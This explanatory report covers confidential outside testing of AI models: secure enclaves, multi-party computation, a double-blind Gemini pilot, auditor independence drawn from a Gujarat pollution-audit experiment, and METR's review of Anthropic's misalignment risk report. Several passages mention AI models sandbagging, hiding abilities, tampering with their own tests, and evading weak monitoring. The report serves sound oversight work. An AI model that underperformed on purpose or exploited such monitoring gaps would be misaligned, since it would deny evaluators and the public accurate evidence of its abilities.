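The usual solution is to test through the developer's API under a contract or a promise not to log prompts. Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether developers' no-retention options apply to outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify that a developer was honouring them. An evaluator also has little power to demand stronger assurances, because most outside testing is voluntary and the developer can withdraw. Even an honest company might accidentally include logged prompts in later training data.

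Alternatively, both sides can give their secrets to an intermediary. This needs no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and both sides have to trust the intermediary to be unbiased and keep the material safe. In July 2026, NIST began a similar programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a sequestered environment. Its first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

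Rajore and colleagues built their open-source system, TRUCE, to support five arrangements:

| Who or what runs the test | What the parties must believe |
|---|---|
| The developer, through its API | The developer will not train on the questions. |
| The test's owner, if the weights are public | The owner runs the test correctly and reports the real result. |
| A third party that receives both the model and the test | The third party leaks neither and reports the real result. |
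| A secure enclave that receives both | The chip's protection works, and the software inside does only what the parties agreed. |
| Both sides' computers, using multi-party computation | The cryptography is sound and, in the fastest systems, both sides follow the instructions. |

### What secrecy costs in time and data

In multi-party computation, each side splits its secret into random-looking pieces, and their two computers work on the pieces. Suppose the evaluator's secret number is 12, the developer's is 30, and they want only the sum. Only the last two digits of each sum count, so the evaluator can split 12 into 57 and 55, which add up to 112. The developer splits 30 into 81 and 49, which add up to 130. One computer adds 57 and 81 and gets 38. The other adds 55 and 49 and gets 4. Those results add up to 42, the right answer, but neither computer could work out the other side's number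 from the piece it received.

With only two numbers, each side could subtract its own from the total to find the other. A test score combines so many numbers that it reveals far less. Multiplying is harder than adding because the computers have to exchange extra messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each token.

Rajore and colleagues timed public models on public tests, using machines with one H100 processor each. Their baseline was an ordinary machine of the kind a trusted third party might use.

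| Model and test | Items | Seconds per item: ordinary machine | Enclave | Multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base on SST2 | 1,821 | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.322 |
| Airavata on IndicXNLI | 5,010 | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.157 |
| Llama 2 7B on Lambada | 5,153 | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 12.269 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 10,000 | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 0.329 |

At these rates, the whole Llama test would take about 4.6 minutes on the ordinary machine or in the enclave, but 17.6 hours with multi-party computation. With multi-party computation, the two computers would also exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data, compared with the 26 gigabytes needed to load the model and test into an enclave. The enclave slowed Llama by 1% and the tiny BERT model by 18%, but each timing comes from only ten samples, so the small differences are approximate.

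Rajore and colleagues call the overhead of multi-party computation tractable, which is fair for short questions and a small model. But they timed language models on samples of 100 tokens. If the time grew in proportion to length, a single million-token attempt, like those Anthropic allowed on the Dyno RNA test, would take Llama 2 7B about 34 hours. The method also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret. An enclave can hide the architecture too, which is one reason the recent trials have used enclaves.

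### How a secure enclave works

Companies can encrypt data on a disk or while sending it over a network. But the operator of a cloud service can normally read data in a machine's memory while the machine is processing it, according to ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency. A secure enclave is meant to prevent this.

The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

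Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. An operator who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data, because no software can read the key out of the chip.

Encrypted memory doesn't protect the data if the software inside the enclave sends it elsewhere. The parties therefore need to know what software is running, and hardware attestation gives them a signed report of it. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program that runs the test. The chip then signs the full set of hashes to produce the report.

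Trask and colleagues describe the checks each party should make before it sends any data. The report's signature should trace back to the manufacturer's certificate. The report should contain a random number the party has just supplied, which shows that nobody is replaying an old report. The hashes should match those of the software the party expects. The party uses a new public key, generated inside the enclave and included in the report, to set up an encrypted connection that ends in the software it has just checked.

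A matching hash shows that the enclave is running a particular file, but not what the file does. The software's makers can let others find out by publishing the source code and making the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file with the same hash. Somebody still has to read the source code and understand it. If the operator substituted altered software, one honest person who rebuilt the published code and reported a different hash would be enough to expose the change.

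The deepest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed, so users have to trust the chip maker for those. Trask and colleagues point out that every customer's chip runs the same microcode, which makes it hard for a cloud operator to alter it for one victim.

### Getting both sides to approve the code

So far this protects one customer from a cloud operator. To protect two customers from each other, the enclave must run only code that both have approved. This is simple if the code isn't secret. Two millionaires who want to know who is richer could read a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and each send in their bank balance.

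The code used in an AI test may also be secret, because a developer's program for running its model can reveal the architecture, and an evaluator's program can reveal how it marks answers. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations on an agreed list. The list could include adding two grids of numbers, for example, but nothing that sends data over a network. An evaluator's hidden code must also avoid operations that would put the model's weights into the results.

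The full procedure, which uses OpenMined's free PySyft software, works like this:

1. One side rents the enclave and starts it. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both sides request the attestation report and check it.
3. If necessary, each side supplies a fake model or fake questions in the right format, so that the other can write code that will work with the real ones.
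4. Each side sends its code and secret material into the enclave, then reviews the other's code.
5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

The developer can therefore be assured of the evaluator's conduct without reading the questions.

### A rehearsal with public material

In 2024 OpenMined tried an earlier version of the procedure with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test used GPT-2, an old public model, instead of an Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset instead of the institute's secret questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the test as a trial run for a case where both the model and the questions would need to be private.

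The enclave ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA provided the services that checked the attestation. Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for a commercial model.

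The trial showed that two organizations could follow the procedure. It did not show that either would trust it with a real secret.

### The double-blind pilot of 2026

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. The outside partners were OpenMined, MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing.

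AVERI and Singapore's institute ran separate evaluations. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, an MLCommons test of how models respond to hazardous requests. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

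For the AVERI evaluation, Google sent the model's weights into an enclave with a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's replies and judged them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or replies.

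This improves on the 2024 trial because Google put a commercial model into the enclave and MLCommons risked prompts that it could not have reused in the same way after a leak. The prompts should also remain usable, unlike those sent through an ordinary API.

Trask and colleagues do not report test scores or the number of prompts, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure but not about how safe Gemini is. They also report no measured running time. Their figure of less than 5% for the slowdown from the enclave comes from an earlier NVIDIA article.

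Most of the effort still went into work done by people. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, as in 2024. They hope evaluators will eventually need to check only something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

### What the evaluators still had to trust Google for

The announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states without qualification that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical paper is more cautious and describes three gaps in the protection.

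The plan required the model's hidden code to use only operations from open-source libraries, but rewriting Gemini to meet this condition would have been too much work. The evaluators therefore could not inspect all of Google's code or check it against the agreed list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the set-up.

Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system. Google publishes its source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical file. An evaluator can confirm that the enclave is running the file Google published, but cannot independently confirm that this file came from the public source code.

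Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues recommend instead that each party check the chip's signature itself, without relying on a central service.

These gaps matter more together than separately. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to break one, and that they have little reason to do so. In this pilot, the evaluators were hiding their prompts from Google, which developed the model, ran the cloud and verified the report. There is no sign that Google read the prompts, but the evidence that it could not is weaker than "double-blind" suggests. Half of the paper's 30 authors also list Google as an affiliation.

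Evaluators could reduce their dependence on the developer by using another company's cloud, as in the 2024 trial. The developer would then have to send its weights, in encrypted form, to a company that may be a competitor.

### Flaws in the chips

Every enclave depends on its chip maker. If the secrets in a chip leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify chips, a false report could look genuine. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which also proposes testing models in enclaves, has the same dependence.

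Researchers have also found ways around the protection. Attacks have recovered data left in a processor's internal buffers, deliberately caused hardware faults, or inferred secrets from clues such as how long a computation took. Manufacturers have fixed many of these flaws, but a user can't be sure that no others remain.

In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), ANSSI judges enclaves a useful extra layer of defence, but notes that they lack security certifications and does not consider them secure enough against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. Such an attack is close to the worst case for an AI evaluator, because the developer or its parent company may administer the machine the evaluator uses. An enclave protects well against careless logging and ordinary snooping, but an evaluator whose questions would be dangerous if they leaked would be wise to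 keep the contract as well.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that attestation could stop an advanced AI model from tampering with its own test, because the enclave's hash would no longer match. But the chip signs hashes that the enclave takes as its software loads, so a change made during the test might go undetected unless the enclave kept measuring its software.

### Larger models and access to their internals

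Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one processor, but the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their system to groups of machines with encrypted connections between them. This creates new risks, since somebody who watched the timing of messages between processors might learn about the model's design.

Some of the engineering already exists. In November 2025 Google launched Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models in its cloud while hiding users' data from the company. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* (2025), the machines check one another's attestation before they connect. Google runs the service itself, so an evaluator who relied on a similar service would still face the trust problem of the pilot.

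Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested a much larger model in an enclave. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the think tank ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 processors. Tinfoil, the company that published the article, also supplied the enclave platform, so McCann-Sayles and Verma have an interest in the result.

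Pour Demain also wanted to use vllm-lens, a tool that copies the values a model computes at each layer. Evaluators might use these values to look for abilities that a model doesn't show in its answers. The enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use, but by 33.4% with the tool switched on.

The extra delay arises because the enclave has to encrypt everything sent between the main processor and the graphics processor. Normally the graphics processor records the steps for producing a token and replays them after a single instruction. The tool doesn't work during a replay, so the main processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions for every token.

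The percentages leave out most of the added time. In a more detailed breakdown, one job took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use outside an enclave and 0.494 seconds inside. With the tool, it took 1.567 seconds outside and 2.168 seconds inside. The enclave made the job with the tool take 38% longer, but the tool and the enclave together made it take nearly five times as long as ordinary use outside the enclave. Better software could remove much of this delay, for example by sending separate instructions only for the layers that the evaluator wants to examine.

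Letting evaluators look inside a model also makes the model harder to keep secret, because an outsider who collected enough internal values might be able to reconstruct part of it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators useful signals without the raw weights. It also proposes controls on how much information may leave the enclave.

### Good questions and the right model

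A test can be bad even if an enclave runs it correctly. Attestation shows which software handled the questions, but not whether the questions measure what the test's name suggests or whether the answer key is right.

Hiding the questions from the developer may make errors harder to find, since its engineers can't point out that the model's "wrong" answer was right. They also can't help the evaluator draw out the model's full abilities. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's comment that it could have helped the group now called METR find more worrying behaviour in an early audit if it had known more about the group's approach. Evaluators who use an enclave therefore have a greater need for confidential review by outside experts.

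An enclave makes it harder for a developer to test many versions of a model in secret and publish only the best result, because every run needs the evaluator's approval. But the two sides could agree to drop a bad result, and if only one side receives the results, that side could hide a bad one alone. In the 2024 trial, both sides had a log of every action. Publishing the number of runs from such a log would help readers judge whether any scores had been left out.

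An enclave also doesn't stop a developer from swapping versions between the test and commercial release. A commitment to the weights, checked inside the enclave, would tie the test to a specific model, but it wouldn't show that the public gets the same one. To show that, the developer would also have to run its public service in attested enclaves or supply proofs with its replies, and link those enclaves or proofs to the same commitment.

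Even the same weights can perform very differently depending on which company runs them. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 companies, and the model scored around 80% through some and below 40% through others. The causes of such gaps included truncated replies and settings that the companies passed on incorrectly. Filters can further complicate safety tests, because a public service may have filters around the model that the enclave lacks, or vice versa.

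An evaluator can roughly check whether the model in the enclave matches the one in the public service by sending the same prompts to both. Suppose it sends 1,000 prompts to each, and both give unsafe replies about 10% of the time. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 2.6 percentage points, so the check could detect a very different model but not a slightly altered one. The evaluator would have to use prompts it was willing to reveal, because the developer would see those sent to the public service.

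## What makes an outside auditor believable?

Even with enclaves and cryptography, someone must still read the questions, check the answers and judge what a score means. Readers who can't do this themselves need an auditor, a body outside the developer that checks a test, its results or claims based on them. They can rely on the auditor only if it is competent, has enough access, is independent of the developer and is free to publish what it finds.

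### Four requirements

Suppose a developer gives an accounting firm every question in a private virology test, unlimited use of the model and permission to publish anything. The firm has no stake in the result, but if nobody on its staff knows virology, it may approve an answer key full of mistakes. Even a specialist who measures a score correctly can draw the wrong conclusion from it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the specific settings tested.

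Even a good auditor can miss problems when its access to a model is poor. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share a single API connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. A skilled and independent team might honestly report finding no dangerous abilities, when it simply had no time to look properly.

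The kind of access an auditor has matters as well as the amount. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. With black-box access, the evaluator only sends prompts and reads replies. Grey-box access includes some of the model's internal values, and white-box access includes everything. Outside evaluators mostly get black-box access, which may not reveal abilities that a model keeps out of its replies.

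Auditors can lack independence even when the companies they evaluate don't pay them. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan describes evaluators who feel they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, also told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with companies because companies give access voluntarily. Auditors who depend on that access may soften their description of a problem even when they have permission to publish the finding.

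An auditor may do everything else well and still not inform the public if it isn't free to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside evaluators generally work under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and that companies sometimes don't name them. If a company hires three auditors and lets only the most favourable one publish, readers have the same problem as when a developer publishes only its best run.

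In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that addresses three of the four requirements. They urged companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, and to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff.

### The Gujarat experiment

There is good experimental evidence about auditors' independence, but it comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire and pay an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator.

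Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, even though auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

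The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
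3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeats back-checks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which readings the colleges would choose.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

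Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers' estimates imply these results across all pollutants:

| | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Back-check readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

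The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors had favoured readings just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' readings fell in this range, compared with 14% of the back-checks at the same plants, so some false reporting continued.

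Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported more violations at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come from better auditors joining it.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

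The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few very dirty plants under the old system strongly affected it. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for them at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor can take the higher pay and still invent the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone occasionally checks the work.

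### A market with few auditors and few developers

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI models, mostly at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes.

Assigning auditors at random is much less useful when few are qualified. If only one group can judge a virology test, there is no other group to draw. With three or four qualified groups, a random draw would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one. Each assignment might have to last several years, because an auditor needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

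Paying auditors from a common pool carries over better. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments fund one together, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A pool would also make auditors less dependent on individual clients. In other industries, independence rules often treat a client as a threat once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor with six equal clients would get about 17% from each, so a firm that worked only for the leading AI developers could hardly stay below either limit.

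Back-checks may be easier for AI than for factories in one respect, because a developer can preserve the exact model and settings for a second test, while a plant's waste water changes from day to day. Finding someone to do them may be harder. The engineering colleges in Gujarat were experienced and did not compete for the audits, but the few groups able to repeat an AI evaluation may be the auditor's competitors or partners. Government institutes and universities would be the closest equivalent to the colleges.

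A bigger difference is that the Gujarat audits were compulsory. A plant that failed to submit one risked closure, and the regulator could punish a plant for a bad report. An AI developer in a voluntary scheme can refuse an auditor it dislikes. Even a truthful report may change little unless a regulator, customer or insurer acts on it.

### How many findings to recheck

An AI audit contains many small findings that a second party can repeat, such as whether the answer to item 40 is right or whether the evaluator marked a reply correctly. Suppose 10% of an auditor's findings are wrong. If a back-checker repeats 22 of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

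1 − 0.90²² = 90%.

This assumes that the auditor could not predict which findings the back-checker would choose, that the back-checker has the same access as the auditor, and that it recognizes every error it sees. The formula also assumes a very long list of findings. The chance is slightly higher on a short list: with 60 findings, six of them wrong, it is 94%.

The assumption that the back-checker recognizes every error matters most. A back-checker that recognizes only half of them would find at least one error 68% of the time, and would have to recheck 45 findings to get back to 90%. If it misses all the same kinds of errors as the auditor, it won't find any, however many findings it rechecks. The back-checker should also sample findings from the whole audit. If the auditor misunderstood one part of a test, most of the errors may be there, and 22 findings from another part could all be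 correct.

A single error doesn't prove that an auditor is unreliable. An auditor that gets 2% of its findings wrong has about a 36% chance of making at least one error in 22 findings. The direction of the errors can be more revealing, as it was in Gujarat. If a back-check finds five errors and all of them favour the client, the auditor may be biased. If each error were equally likely to go either way, all five would favour the client only one time in 32.

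### How an auditor can build a record

Back-checks mainly test whether an auditor did the work properly. An auditor of private tests can also build up evidence that its judgement is good without publishing items still in use.

Two auditors could run the same hidden set on the same model without seeing each other's results. Brundage and colleagues suggest using agreement between auditors as a measure of quality, and having an oversight body get a second auditor to repeat some audits. On a 300-item test where the model gets about 60%, chance alone could put the two scores up to about 8 points apart, or less if the model tends to pass the same items each time. A larger gap suggests that the auditors used different prompts, tools or marking. If the test is for a dangerous ability, the higher score deserves more attention, because the other auditor may not have drawn out everything the model can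 do.

Agreement between the auditors would support the claims about test conditions and scoring. It would not show that the answer key is right, because both auditors used the same one. The second run might also give the developer another look at the questions.

The organizer could also check auditors by planting faults, such as wrong answers in a test's key or a model trained to sandbag (perform badly on purpose). Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by the economist Rahman for a similar scheme, in which an employer randomly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it.

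An auditor that finds nine out of ten faults in a test with planted faults has a measured detection rate of 90%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 98%. The test should also include sound cases, because an auditor that flagged everything would catch every fault. It would be most informative if auditors couldn't tell it from ordinary work, since people tend to take more care when they know they are being tested.

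When a test's owner publishes a random sample of retired items, the auditor can add the model's answers and the auditor's own grades and reasons. Outside experts can then see how well the auditor judged difficult answers.

Recorded predictions test whether an auditor understands what its results mean. An auditor might give a 10% chance that outsiders will defeat a model's safeguards within 90 days of release, publish a commitment to that prediction, and reveal the prediction later. Out of 20 unrelated predictions at 10%, about two should come true. If five or more did, the auditor was probably too optimistic, because that would happen only about 4% of the time if the true chance was 10%. This works only for events that happen fairly often, because an auditor that predicts no catastrophe this year will usually be right even if its work is poor.

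Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. An auditor then can't quietly choose the criteria that give the answer its client wants.

A public record of corrections can show what an auditor got wrong, who found the mistake and which conclusions changed. Epoch AI's changelogs for FrontierMath do part of this. A short list of corrections could mean that an auditor makes few mistakes or that nobody has looked for them, so the record should also say how many findings someone has rechecked.

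### AVERI's assurance levels

Readers also need to know how thorough an audit was. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded AVERI to promote outside audits. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how confident an auditor is in its conclusions.

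| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with API access and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with some model internals, samples of logs and staff interviews | Careless practices and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sampled areas, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
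| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models, training data and decisions | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

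The levels would support different claims about a hidden test. At AAL-1, an auditor can run its own private questions but mostly relies on the company's account of how it trained the model. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, looks for results that the company left out and checks that the model it examined is the one the public uses. But it sees only part of the training data, so a firm conclusion that the company never trained on the test would probably require AAL-3.

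In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for the most advanced AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels were not yet feasible. The rules on independence become stricter at each level, and from AAL-3 someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

A high level means the auditor has strong evidence for its conclusion, even if the conclusion is that a system is dangerous. For example, an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor.

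### Accreditation

Few readers can judge an auditor's skill for themselves. In September 2026, leading AI companies agreed at the White House to use outside auditors, but the accord has no detailed standards for what those auditors must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Other industries deal with the problem of judging auditors through accreditation, in which a recognized body checks that an auditor is fit to do a particular kind of work.

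ISO and IEC, two international standards organizations, publish the usual requirements. ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing laboratories, among other things, to use valid methods and, where possible, compare their results with those of other laboratories. ISO/IEC 17020 applies to inspection bodies, which often rely more on professional judgement. An AI auditor may do both kinds of work, running a test as a laboratory would and judging the test's design as an inspector would.

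A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to bodies that audit AI management systems, which are companies' policies and procedures for handling AI. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard* reports that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance, many of them AI developers. The British Standards Institution (BSI) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. But a company with sound procedures can still publish a wrong score, and an auditor of its management system might never notice the error.

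An accreditor can also watch an auditor at work. Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, announced that it had become an accredited assessor for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Before accrediting the firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) observed its audit of Cresta, a customer service platform. This is more direct evidence of competence than a certificate based on paperwork, though it covers only one audit and Sensiba knew that AIUC was watching. The same company also launched the standard, approves the auditors and carries out the technical tests that form part of the assessment.

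Brundage and colleagues propose separate credentials for auditors in specialties such as biosecurity. They also propose an oversight body that could inspect audits and withdraw credentials, modelled on the one the US created for financial auditors after scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Tlaie and Farrell propose that national authorities, such as AI safety institutes, accredit evaluators. Accreditation can support competence and, to some extent, independence, but an accredited auditor still has to obtain access and the right to publish.

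### Objections to relying on auditors

Audits cost money, and so do the tests auditors need. A million dollars is a small sum for a leading developer, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a startup might abandon a product because it could not afford an audit. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the Gujarat reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. The benefits of AI audits are much harder to estimate, because some of the harms they are meant to prevent have never happened.

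Auditors may also come to serve their clients' interests. Siegel-Singh compares AI auditing with bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Duflo and colleagues observe that even very concentrated markets in the United States did not produce reliable reports without oversight, although in theory auditors have more reputation to lose when there are few firms.

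A common pool would remove only part of this pressure, because auditors would still want access and might hope to work for the companies later. A waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies would help. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes a 12-month rule in a new California law. Brundage and colleagues also see promise in payment by insurers, who lose money when an auditor understates a risk. They recommend further research before settling on one approach, because little evidence exists on how well the alternatives work.

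Strict independence rules are harder to apply because experts are scarce, and many people who understand advanced AI own shares in the companies that make it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit, but let other staff take part if they disclose theirs. They also suggest training academics as auditors. If governments required deep audits of every model before there were enough qualified people, auditors might rush the work.

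Finally, buyers may mistake a seal of approval for proof of safety. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports a survey, cited by BSI, in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organization had validated them. BSI sells such assessments. One examines how well a company manages a product's risks, and companies that pass receive a "Mark of Trust". A buyer could easily read that mark as a promise about how the product behaves.

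Auditors can reduce this danger by stating exactly what they checked and when the conclusion stops applying. Brundage and colleagues would have a certificate lapse or drop to a lower level when the company makes an important change to its model or safeguards. For a hidden test, an auditor's statement might read:

> We checked 30 randomly chosen items out of 300 and found no errors. We repeated the scoring for those items. We did not examine the training data or assess whether the model is safe. Our conclusions apply only to the version tested in March.

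## What do outside auditors of AI tests do now, and under what rules?

For now, outside auditors examine AI developers mostly by invitation. For example, METR published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026 after reading an unpublished version of the report.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low" in that month's report.

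The estimate in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that the company could probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests of its models and of the software that monitors them, so readers have to take much of it on trust.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples the company had withheld from the public, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. In its March 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2026) also used its own measurements of the model and early results from tests it had not released.

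The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July 2026 was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

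They were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the methods never raise a false alarm. If the methods would catch a high risk 95% of the time, a reassuring result should lower that chance to about 0.6%. If they would catch it only half the time, the chance should fall only to about 5%.

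### What a reader without access learns

METR's reason for agreeing is at least as useful to readers as its agreement, because if the risk is low mostly due to what the models can't do, the conclusion may not hold for a more capable model.

Readers also learn from the review that some of the withheld evidence is a reason to trust the monitoring less. With only the public report, they might have assumed that the missing examples made no difference to the argument. They still can't tell how much less to trust the monitoring, or whether they would have interpreted the examples as METR did.

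The review is much weaker evidence for any particular test score. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a report, so they could judge whether the tests, as Anthropic described them, supported its argument, but could not confirm that the answers were right, that the models had never trained on the items, or that Anthropic had reported every run.

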